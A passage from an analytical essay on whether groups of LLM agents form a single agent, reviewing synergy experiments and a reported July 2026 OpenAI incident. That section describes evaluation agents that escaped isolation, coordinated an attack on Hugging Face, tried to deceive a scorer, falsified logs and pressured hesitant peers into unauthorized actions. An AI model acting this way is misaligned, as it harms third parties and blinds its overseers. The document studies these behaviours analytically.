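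The third prompt therefore contains an instruction to produce the behavior the experiment is meant to detect. If groups behave differently under it, that would show that the instruction had an effect, but not that the agents would have worked out complementary roles on their own.

Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, using 100 groups per condition for each model. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the results may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

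### Three tests for synergy

Riedl expresses each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target. With a target of 55 and ten agents, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 6 is 0.5 too high. The ten deviations add up to the group's total error, which is the macro variable V. Because games are short, the main analysis reduces each quantity to two values, high and low. X_k is agent k's deviation, and a prime marks the next round.

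The pairwise test measures how much two agents' present guesses reveal together, but not separately, about their next two guesses. A group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. The test needs no macro variable, but it cannot detect synergy that exists only among three or more agents.

The macro test compares how well the group error predicts itself with how well the individual guesses predict it:

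I(V;V′) − Σ I(X_k;V′)

Suppose the error alternates between high and low, so the present error gives 1 bit of information about the next one. If each of the ten guesses separately gives 0.05 bits, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all ten agents raise and lower their guesses together, each guess gives the full bit, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula then subtracts the same bit ten times, so a negative score does not rule out synergy, as Riedl and Rosas point out.

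A positive score doesn't prove that the agents interact, either. If the three coin-tossing members of the voting panel keep their votes in the next round, the score is again 0.43 bits, although no member has influenced another.

The pairwise test has a similar weakness. If two agents make independent guesses, each equally likely to be high or low, and then repeat them, Riedl's main formula wrongly gives 1 bit of synergy. His check formula, which also gave the wrong result for the two subagents that had researched different companies, gives the same answer here. Riedl and Rosas now recommend reporting a second measure from a different family, so that the two results can differ.

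The third test concerns triplets of agents. I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the next group error, and G₃ is how much I₃ exceeds the information from the best pair among them. If G₃ is zero, two of the agents predict the error as well as all three do. Riedl divides I₃ by the entropy of V to get what he calls total stability. It is 0 if the three guesses give no information about the next error and 1 if they determine whether it will be high or low.

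### Two ways to shuffle a game

Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same game. One kind of shuffle swaps the agents' guesses within each round. If agent A always guesses 4 and agent B always guesses 7, each has a mixture of 4s and 7s after the shuffle. This removes the lasting difference between A and B but keeps the total in every round the same.

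The other shuffle cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranges the blocks, keeping all the agents' guesses from each round together. Each guess still belongs to the same agent, but many of the links between consecutive rounds are broken. If the real game scores higher than these shuffled versions, the order of the rounds matters.

The second shuffle also disrupts each agent's own habits, such as repeating a guess, so agents who never influence one another could still score higher than the shuffled data. Riedl therefore adds two corrections. One removes any steady upward or downward trend from each agent's guesses. The other subtracts the guesses of a simple program that performs binary search and ignores the other players. Synergy that remains after this subtraction is harder to explain by ten agents each following the feedback independently.

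### What the tests found

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. A small p-value is therefore evidence for an effect, but it does not measure the effect's size.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro score above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
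| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy with three values per guess, after subtracting the binary-search program | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |
| Total stability above zero | p = 0.976 | p = 0.858 | p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The first two rows contain some evidence of synergy in every condition, and it is weakest in the third condition. Riedl writes in the summary that both measures are significantly elevated in that condition, but the paper's figures do not support this.

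The third row supports the opposite conclusion. Riedl reads it as evidence that only the agents who thought about the others complemented one another in a way that cannot be explained by each agent following the feedback separately. However, when he corrects the same three-valued data only for steady trends, the third condition fails (p = 0.991) and the other two pass. He attributes the failure to sparse data. Because the pairwise synergy result depends heavily on the correction, it is weak evidence for ranking the three conditions.

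Results for single groups are weaker still. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the macro test at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce. The evidence becomes very strong (p below 10⁻¹⁶) only when Riedl combines all the groups. An operator with one pipeline could not rely on this test to tell whether the pipeline has synergy.

Total stability differs most clearly between conditions. Under the third prompt, three agents' guesses help predict whether the group's next error will be high or low, but under the other two they do not. Riedl calls this a shift from a chaotic regime to a stable one. Yet G₃ is about zero in the third condition, so a pair of agents predicts the error about as well as a triplet. He concludes that the agents align with the shared feedback and that their collective state is "informationally redundant". This alignment makes the group more predictable, but it is hardly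 evidence that the group is more than the sum of its agents.

The agents also became more different from one another. A separate statistical test checked whether some agents consistently guessed higher or lower than the rest, or changed their guesses at a different rate. It found such differences in more groups with personas than without, and in still more when the agents also had to think about the others. The choice of personas made no detectable difference to success. Differences between agents are not enough on their own to solve the task. The test found them in at least 80% of the small Llama model's groups in every condition, but those groups solved at most 14% of their games.

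### Synergy, redundancy and success

GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. The results for the other models were mixed.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate of all four models. Adding the instruction to think about others raised it further only for the larger Llama model, by just two percentage points.

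Riedl also examined which GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The positive coefficient means synergy was more useful in groups with more redundancy, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs enough redundancy to keep its members aimed at the same target and enough synergy for their contributions to complement each other.

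This relationship is difficult to establish because a game ends when the group succeeds. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop measurable patterns, which could make synergy look like a cause of failure. Riedl therefore measured only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to allow for the 23% of games that had already ended. The result is still a correlation, and it does not show that increasing both quantities would improve performance. Riedl also estimated how much the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy, and the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

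He does not claim that ten agents are better than one. A single agent that could name the total itself would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. He also warns against inferring human-like cognition or consciousness from synergy, which occurs in much simpler systems.

### Later evidence and the argument about emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas used these experiments to argue more broadly that claims of emergence should rest on information decomposition. Researchers often speak of emergence when several models together outperform each one alone, but Riedl and Rosas object that such claims are usually too informal to compare or properly dispute. The guessing game gives some support to this view, because GPT-4.1's success rates did not differ between the conditions, although total stability differed sharply.

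But the tests address a narrower question than the word "emergence" suggests. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so he can conclude that their wording changed the measurements. To learn how one agent's guess affects the others, he would have had to change individual guesses during a game. Riedl and Rosas distinguish synergy in observed data from synergy under intervention, but their paper is not an independent check on the experiments because Riedl conducted them.

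*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) provides independent evidence about the game. It compares groups of 2 to 17 people with same-sized groups of models from 2024 and 2025. In some games, the players learned exactly how far off their total was, so a perfect correction would equal the error. Human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, while model groups corrected about 139%, overshooting the target.

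Some people also learned to keep their guess fixed. In the largest groups, 19% of human players did so throughout a game with numerical feedback, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this in any condition. In small groups, Maini and colleagues advised the models to develop consistent roles, but this brought no systematic improvement. Mixing different models did not help either. These results make it doubtful that the differences Riedl found between agents amount to a useful division of labour, though a model can consistently guess low without keeping exactly the same number.

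The gap between people and models was small in the games most like Riedl's, in which 10 to 17 players learned only whether the total was too high or too low. People averaged 12.85 rounds and the models between 12.40 and 14.60, with unsolved games counted as 15. Maini and colleagues did not repeat Riedl's information tests, so their results neither confirm nor refute the synergy he reported.

The researchers also changed the models' behaviour directly by training a small Qwen model to keep its previous guess. They tested versions from successive stages of training, over which the model went from almost never keeping its guess to almost always keeping it. Groups often solved the most games with versions in between, which would be expected if the task needs some players to keep their guesses while others adjust.

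### Ten boundaries around one shared signal

The feedback is the only channel between the agents. Each agent has a clean Markov blanket by design, consisting of its prompt (its instructions, its own earlier guesses and the feedback on them) and its next guess. The channel is also very narrow, since an agent receives only one of two words, or at most 1 bit, in each unsuccessful round, while ten guesses from 0 to 50 can take about 57 bits to specify.

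A clean blanket is compatible with synergy in the group. Whether the total is too high depends on all ten guesses, and the program that adds them up is outside every agent. So at least part of the synergy may come from the addition, as it came from the counting rule in the voting panel.

Krakauer and colleagues' method of enlarging a system would nevertheless favour the group. Suppose a total of 60 was too high in an earlier round and the ten current guesses again add up to 60. An analyst who has all ten agents' histories and current guesses can predict the feedback with certainty, so the environment adds nothing and nC is 0. One agent's history contains only its own guesses, so given that history, "too high" and "too low" might be equally likely, in which case nC for that agent is 1 bit. Adding the other nine agents lowers nC and cannot lower A*, so the group is the better unit. This follows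 from the design of the game, and Riedl did not measure nC or A*.

Doubrovinski's intervention conditions give a different count, because under them the agents do not form one individual from one round to the next. If a researcher changes one agent's guess from 5 to another number, the other agents can detect the change only if it affects the feedback. Even then, the feedback is a single word, so they cannot tell which of the 50 other numbers the researcher chose. This means that a researcher cannot recover most changes from another agent's next prompt, as the conditions require.

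### Whose goal it is

In all three conditions, each agent's prompt gives it the goal of helping the group's guesses add up to the mystery number. The experimenter wrote this goal, and each agent has it separately. The experimenter's program also stores the target, calculates the error and determines when the game ends. To count as a single agent under List and Pettit's theory, the ten agents would need beliefs and goals as a group, and these would have to guide what the group does.

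The information in the ten models' combined histories is the closest thing to a group belief. If a total of 50 was too low and a total of 60 too high, the histories together imply that the target is between 51 and 59. No agent can work this out from its own history, and no process reads all ten, so nothing in the group can act on it. A group that held this belief and wanted to find the target would try a total of about 55 instead of returning to 50 or 60.

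The causal test of collective agency gives a similar result. A competent single agent that controlled all ten guesses would always finish within nine rounds, but only about 23% of the GPT-4.1 groups did. A model of a less competent agent might fit better, but it would also have to predict what the group does when its members or task change.

The agents' written reasoning is not strong evidence of a shared plan either. In one transcript from the third condition, an agent hopes that the others will "flank me with 8 and 10" to box in the mystery number. But the game adds the guesses together, so an 8 and a 10 would not box in the number as they could if each player were trying to guess it alone.

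A researcher could test whether the agents pursue the stated goal or only follow the advice to use binary search. If the target is 55 and nine agents have narrowed their guesses to 5 or 6, the researcher could fix the tenth agent's guess at 50, which would make the total too high unless the others guess lower. Agents that only follow the search procedure would stay at 5 or 6, because the earlier feedback seemed to rule out anything lower, while agents that pursue the goal would abandon that range and try 0 or 1. Abandoning the range would show that the goal guides their guesses, but this could still be the goal in each agent's own prompt and not a further goal of the group.

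## OpenAI's evaluation agents in July 2026

The ten guessers could influence one another only through one word of feedback per round. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a channel that carried much more information, and they used it to exchange plans, files and orders. Nobody had designed them as a pipeline, so an analyst cannot use the design to decide which groups of agents to consider as units.

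### From separate runs to a shared board

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own isolated computing environment, but the runs shared an internal service that supplied software packages. The isolation failed, and agents began to leave messages for one another on the shared service and to reach the internet.

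The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal-only OpenAI research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

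Most of the agents on the board were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn more about this scorer. The agents spent days on this problem, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

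Cotra (2026) writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that before the investigation she thought several subagents might have come from one initial agent. She instead found "1200 completely separate agents".

### Who set the tasks

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a new "boss", the successor to the agent that had founded the board. The successor appeared about ten hours after the founder's first message, with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the successor took over much of the coordination. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work originating with the successor.

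"Hierarchy" probably overstates the successor's control. It sent an estimated 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July. It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated, including the one that first ran its own commands on the company's servers. Many agents also chose their own work from the projects they saw on the board.

The agents developed rules to protect shared work, using words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". One team had made a single agent responsible for a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner did not answer, a teammate considered how another agent had handled a similar absence, then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the restored file unchanged. In less successful cases, one agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky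 proposal before proceeding, and some agents ignored holds or overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents adopted digital signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

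### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they flag. They could not run the main model, so they could study what its agents had done but not test how they would act under different conditions.

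Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to have agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, read most of them. They noticed no lies in this analysis but cannot rule them out. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. This seriously limits any verdict about group agency, because much of the evidence is the agents' own talk of teams, owners and a "collective".

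The final set of transcripts was also selective, because OpenAI searched for agents that had interacted with the board. It therefore offers little basis for comparing those agents with the many that never found the board.

### The designed boundary and the actual one

OpenAI's design included no path from one run's output to another run's input. The shared service was supposed to deliver packages that did not depend on what other agents were doing. Once agents left messages on the service, one agent's reasoning could change another's next step.

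Each run still had a Markov blanket, because the messages could reach its model only as text in its context window. But an analyst who drew the boundary from the design would have left out the board and measured infiltration from other runs. Adding everything the run read from the board to the boundary removes this infiltration. The blanket criterion therefore shows that the runs were no longer independent, but not that they had become one agent.

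The actual boundary is hard to draw completely. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the shared service, but agents also exchanged files on outside websites. Other agents had set up a rival board about five hours earlier, but it attracted fewer users.

Some agents also used the board as memory. An agent's environment occasionally reset, which could return the agent to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board. Agents began to save copies of their notes there. After a reset, an agent could recover its own findings the same way it read other agents' findings, so whether the board was a mailbox or part of the agent depended on who had written the entry.

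Some similarities between agents did not come from messages. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first, and its mailbox caught on. A third agent then inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the new convention. The first two probably acted alike because similar models faced the same clutter on the board, whereas the third copied what it saw. The messages alone would hardly reveal this difference, but Wijk and colleagues could detect it because they also had the agents' reasoning.

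### Plans that outlasted their authors

On 9 July, an agent proposed an experiment to learn about the scorer. The agent that ran it could not benefit, because the result would reach the board only after that agent had finished. Early attempts produced little and the idea faded. The successor revived it, appointed new owners and told them to recruit agents with little budget left. On 11 July, one recruit's experiment returned useful information, which later agents used in their own attempts. Cotra describes such projects as lasting several agent "lifetimes".

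This continuity favours a larger unit on the information criterion, because the board and the remaining agents still contained most of what determined the project's next step after a recruit's run and state had ended. Adding the founder's file to the successor should raise A* and lower nC, as adding a plan did for the process that continued the database transfer.

The case for continuing the enlargement to all 1,200 agents is less clear. Adding agents cannot lower A*, but each one brings in its own program, web pages and replies from outside servers, which can raise nC. The procedure might stop at a coordinator, the agents working on its assignments and the part of the board they used. Nobody has calculated A* or nC for the incident, so this conclusion is based on how the agents were reportedly organised.

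Copies of one model make such a calculation harder, because two copies with the same task may take the same approach without exchanging messages. An analyst who records the task can explain this similarity, but may still miss correlations that a coordinator creates. For example, a coordinator might toss a coin to decide which of two agents writes a program and which tests it. Even if the analyst knows the task, learning one agent's job then provides 1 bit of information about the other's, unless the analyst has already read the coordinator's assignment.

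### Falsified logs

All of these measures assume the logs are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and expect the real share to be somewhat higher. The agents falsified entries to deceive the automated scorer, and those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More extensive falsifications might have been harder to detect.

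OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This finding and the investigators' could both be correct if the investigators received a different set of records. An outside analyst would have to know which records were reliable before calculating anything from them.

The false entries misrepresented what an agent had done, but the transcript still contained the output it had read. This would distort measures of how an agent affects its surroundings more directly than measures of how its surroundings affect it. Suppose an agent runs program 1 or program 2 with even odds, and another agent's next step depends on which program ran. With an accurate log, the measured influence is 1 bit. If the log always shows program 1, the measured influence is zero. False entries can also make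 agents appear to have acted alike when they did different things, as when forty agents insert the same line into their logs.

The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how large the error would be. A transcript can contain thousands of steps, and a single false entry could hide the one step at which the agent acted on another's instruction. Averaging over more transcripts would not solve this problem if agents falsify the same kind of step each time.

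The board provides a partial check on the transcripts, because a message there is evidence that someone wrote it even if no transcript records it. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in 6 more. However, some transcripts lacked part of an agent's activity, and none included exact times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. In a test on known times, their median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. If the order of two actions is uncertain, an analyst cannot tell which agent influenced the other.

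### Whether the group had a goal

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access or information that might help the others. This behaviour, together with the division of labour and the rules, makes the group a stronger candidate for agency than the travel mesh, where every component kept its own principal.

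The best evidence for a common goal is that agents risked their own tasks for the group's research. One agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance, but it agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to. Another promised to take part, tried to delay and gave in under pressure. A single agent in charge of all the runs might well sacrifice one to help hundreds. But recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose, and several volunteers reasoned that their chance of success was already close to zero. The agent that had proposed the experiment on the scorer prepared its own experiment, then removed it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

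The rush to attack Hugging Face is weaker evidence that the agents formed a single agent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined, though some perhaps only briefly. A single agent would move its resources to a promising target, but so would hundreds of separate agents that all wanted the same information. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 had an assignment or were following a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. An agent could have several reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents' joint action came from similar individual goals.

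An agent can also adopt another agent's goal out of obedience. One OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate and may have taken messages on the board as instructions. In an example OpenAI gives, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. An agent that does whatever a peer requests resembles the obedient subagent, whose behaviour depends on its latest instruction. Its compliance does not show that it shares a lasting goal with the peer.

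The swarm only partly met Pettit's demand for consistency over time. The teammate that restored the missing file used an earlier decision as a guide, as Pettit expects of a group. But the board had no general procedure for combining its users' judgments into one view. Any agent could issue a hold or a veto, and others could ignore it. OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and cites agents that blocked others' work despite requests to pause. Disobedience alone would not rule out a group agent, since companies have disobedient employees too.

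The group's lack of a settled membership is a bigger problem. An agent joined by finding the board and left when its run ended. No rule determined whose consent counted, so it is unclear whose judgments would make up the group's view. Some agents also bargained, offering to protect another agent's work if it protected theirs. Such bargaining makes more sense between agents with separate interests than within a single agent.

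### Which unit fits best

Two events in the incident resembled experiments a researcher might run. On 6 July, before the main board existed, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which erased an earlier board. By the end of 8 July, new runs had set up at least two boards, and the founder of the main one did not know about the other. The practice returned even though the old messages were gone, which suggests that it came from the model. OpenAI had trained the internal model during a period when agents were using such boards, and the company believes the practice began as a generalisation from authorised training in collaboration.

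Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven agents the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then. The attack slowed, although another coordinator was active on 13 July. Many ordinary participants also stopped, and Hugging Face soon locked out the rest, so the slowdown does not show that the group depended on its coordinators.

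On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain access. They could have done this without sharing any goal with the earlier agents.

The single run is the best-supported agent because it had its own task, context and budget, and could refuse a request. The model is a weaker candidate. Separate runs behaved alike because they shared it, but they also bargained with one another and sometimes obstructed one another's work. Neither the 700 agents that a classifier later identified as attackers nor the 1,200 users of one board made decisions as a group. If there was an agent larger than the single run, it was more likely a project team with a coordinator, owners and working rules, although such teams overlapped and some lasted only hours.

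A controlled experiment could test these possibilities by giving many agents harmless, unsolvable puzzles and a shared board in a sealed environment, then varying the model, the tasks and the membership.

| Candidate unit | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model | Copies with separate boards develop the same plans and rules, while agents on another model do not |
| The single run | An agent leaves the joint project as soon as its own puzzle becomes solvable |
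| A project team | Members stay after their own puzzles become solvable, and replace a lost coordinator |
| The equivalent of the 700 | Agents on the main project make up for one another's losses, but other board users do not help |
| The equivalent of the 1,200 | All board users, including those on other projects, change their work to support a common goal |
| None above the single run | Messages change what agents know and try, but each agent's choices still serve its own puzzle |

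The existing transcripts could support a preliminary version of one of these comparisons. OpenAI's models had previously solved about 7% of the tasks discussed on the board. If agents with those tasks contributed to the joint projects as much as agents with apparently impossible ones, that would be some evidence of a goal beyond their own scores. The comparison would have to account for each agent's remaining budget and for the possibility that some agents did not recognise that their tasks were solvable.

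## Where the criteria disagree and which measurements would decide

The three kinds of criterion rarely pick out the same unit in the six cases. In the table, "derived" means the verdict follows from how the components connect or, for OpenAI's agents, from the investigators' account of what happened. "Measured" means someone calculated the verdict from recorded runs of language models.

| Case | Markov blanket | Information measures | Group or causal criteria |
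|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with isolated subagents | Every level has one (derived) | Orchestrator alone, over a whole round (derived) | Orchestrator with instruments, though a single-agent model may predict the whole across rounds (derived) |
| Voting panel | Every level has one (derived) | Separate members without debate; whole panel if all adopt the first majority (derived) | Can act like one reviewer; group agent only with a record of its rulings (derived) |
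| Shared memory | Each process, and the processes with their store (derived) | Process with file, or file alone, depending on the starting point (derived) | Group agent only if entries bind later processes (derived) |
| Mesh | Each component, once the boundary includes common causes (derived) | Three components together, for a few seconds (derived) | No group agent without a shared rule and ledger (derived) |
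| Ten guessers | Every level has one (derived) | Some synergy in the group (measured); A* and nC favour the group (derived) | No group goal that guides the guesses (derived) |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Each run, with the board's messages in its boundary (derived) | Perhaps a project team with its part of the board (derived) | Single run best supported, project team possible (derived) |

Markov blankets exist at several levels in every case, so they don't favour one count of agents over another. The conflicts are between the other two columns, and sometimes within one of them. Only one entry contains a measurement of language models, and its evidence of synergy was strong on some tests and weak on others.

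### Why the verdicts differ

Some analysts disagree only because they recorded different variables or chose different time steps. A subagent in the double-charge job had an A* of 0 bits over a whole round and 12 bits over a shorter step. Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory does not specify the parts, the target or the time step, and they recommend giving reasons for these choices and reporting at least one alternative. Using the same variables and step may resolve the disagreement. If the verdict changes with the step, each analyst may be right for a different purpose. Someone who wants to interrupt a subagent halfway through its task needs the short step, while someone planning the next round needs the long one.

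Other conflicts arise because one analyst reads logs and another intervenes. The obedient subagent looked autonomous in its logs but entirely dependent on its instructions once a researcher randomised them. Estimates of synergy can also differ between logs and interventions. Riedl and Rosas add that a statistical pattern among three or more components need not come from a mechanism that joins all of them.

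Integration and a common goal can also occur separately. The travel components were informationally closed for a few seconds while serving different principals. The members of a voting panel may never communicate, yet still respond to more serious consequences of failure as one careful reviewer would. In such cases the information measures and the causal test can give opposite results that are both correct, because they measure different properties. An experiment can determine which of the two a pipeline has.

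No experiment can settle what the word "agent" should mean. If an orchestrator reassigns work so well that a single-agent model predicts the whole pipeline's behaviour, Jørgensen and colleagues would count the pipeline as an agent, while List and Pettit would count only the orchestrator. They could disagree about this even if they accepted all the same logs and results. Jørgensen and colleagues claim only that rational, goal-driven behaviour is a useful starting point, not that it is all there is to agency. It makes sense to state which definition a verdict uses and to choose that definition to suit the purpose. A definition based on prediction is enough for an operator who wants to forecast the pipeline's behaviour, but an operator who wants to stop the pipeline needs to find out where the goal is.

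### Two studies that measure integration

*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) tested whether messages between models make their answers converge. Five agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played characters such as an activist, a traditionalist and a sociologist. In each of ten rounds, every agent assessed gender stereotypes about occupations by assigning probabilities to five categories, such as "neutral" or "stereotype-avoidant". From the fifth round on, each prompt also contained the agent's own earlier answer, the average answer of the other four, and an instruction to weight the two, typically about 60% to 40%.

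The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. Liu calculated it between each agent's new answer and a blend of its previous answer with the other agents' answers. The Coupling Amplification Factor is the average divergence divided by the average for agents working alone. A factor below 1 means that the agents' answers shifted less than they did in isolation. Each row below summarises 30 runs.

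| What the agents received | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The other four agents' average answer | 0.803 | 0.740 to 0.873 |
| No messages | 0.978 | 0.912 to 1.050 |
| Irrelevant Wikipedia text of equal length | 1.082 | Not reported |
| The others' average answer, in groups of three | 1.143 | Not reported |

The Wikipedia control shows that extra text alone did not steady the answers. But the factor compares an agent with its own earlier answers, and the prompt reminded each agent of them, so Liu treats the reduction as an upper bound on social influence. A control in which agents receive only their own earlier answer would separate the effect of the reminder from social influence.

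The blending creates another difficulty, because an average of several answers varies less than a single answer. If all five agents drew their answers independently from the same distribution and ignored every message, the expected squared difference between a new answer and a 60–40 blend would be 30% smaller than between a new answer and a single earlier one. Differences between the characters work in the opposite direction, so the net effect is hard to predict. The Wikipedia control rules out this effect only if Liu blended the earlier answers there too. Direct comparisons between agents, on a subset of ten runs, offer some support for convergence. On a scale where 1 means the same proportions, the agents' similarity was above 0.97 with messages and 0.55 to 0.81 without them.

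The coupling lasted only while the agents had each other's answers in their prompts, so a group like this is integrated only during that time. In a variant with ten categories and ten runs, average divergence was 0.046 in rounds where agents saw the others' answers and 0.116 in rounds where they didn't, with no lasting convergence. When agents received updated answers in every round, divergence fell from 0.438 to 0.001.

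The output format can also produce apparent integration. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a factor of 0.034, and in some runs all five agents gave identical probabilities. Liu attributes this mainly to a rigid output format and disabled reasoning, under which the agents copied what they read.

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, looked for both a blanket and synergy in a single group. They simulated 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid, each flying in one of four directions. The birds follow active inference, a theory of behaviour based on the free energy principle. Each bird has a model of what it expects to observe, infers its heading from its neighbours' headings, and acts to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes, and over time the birds align.

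Maisto and colleagues looked for the flock's blanket by counting how often each pair of birds flew in the same direction. They then used a method from graph theory to place the birds on a line, with the cores of two communities towards the ends. They took the birds nearest the middle, typically 10% to 20% of the flock, as the blanket. But this cut-off yields a blanket in any group, even one whose birds fly at random. The method also does not test whether these birds make the inside and the outside statistically independent.

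For the synergy analysis, a predator appeared at a random position at step 5, before the birds had formed a large flock, and again at step 35. Birds that sensed it fled in random directions and alarmed their neighbours. Maisto and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and calculated what each of the 4,950 pairs of birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. They compared the results with those from 500 shuffles of the predator's positions.

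Single birds revealed nothing detectable about the predator, but pairs did. Averaged over all pairs, the synergy exceeded chance only for the second predator, but for adjacent birds it did so for both. Maisto and colleagues interpret this as implicit collective knowledge. That seems too strong, because the information is available to an observer who reads both birds' states, and the flock need not use it. The birds flee at random regardless of where the predator is. The average also includes pairs outside the flock's supposed boundary, so the synergy does not confirm that the boundary is in the right place.

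Both studies therefore give some evidence of integration but none of a common goal. To test for one, the researchers would have had to change what the group had reason to achieve and see whether its members adjusted.

### One pipeline in three versions

Such an experiment could be based on the board-member job. Three model processes list the directors of 60 invented companies from a closed set of documents, so the researcher knows the right answers and can alter any source. The job lasts six rounds. Every process keeps its context window throughout and has the same tools, so any of them could take over another's work.

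In the isolated version, an orchestrator sends briefs to two subagents and receives their reports. The shared-memory version adds a file that all three can read and write. In the version without an orchestrator, three equal workers receive the same request and share the file. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the file, and comparing the last two shows the effect of central control.

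The researcher would log every prompt exactly as the model received it, every output, every tool result, and every change to the file with its author and time. The log should also contain each model's version, sampling settings and random seed. The processes must not be able to edit the log, given the falsified entries in OpenAI's July transcripts.

Four things would then vary at random and independently of one another.

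| What varies | Example | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Message contents | A's report lists 12 unfinished companies in some runs and 20 in others | Whether A's message influences the others or only correlates with their work |
| Component models | A runs on another model, while the others receive A's old reports | Whether A affects them through an unrecorded channel |
| Top-level goal | The user wants as many names as possible, or only names that two documents confirm | Which processes adjust to a new goal |
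| Payoffs | Prompts promise points for a process's own half, or for the complete list | Whether processes help one another only when it raises their own score |

The payoffs are only statements in a prompt, since the models receive no real reward during the job. They still test whether a process's behaviour depends on what it is told it could gain. To test whether a goal spreads, the researcher should tell one process that the goal has changed and see which others respond. The orchestrator is the obvious choice in the first two versions, and in the version without an orchestrator the researcher would pick a worker at random.

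The criteria lead to different expectations for the three versions. The table's expectations for the causal test apply when the researcher slows A's document searches and makes information about the slowdown available to all the processes.

| Criterion | Isolated subagents | Shared memory | No orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
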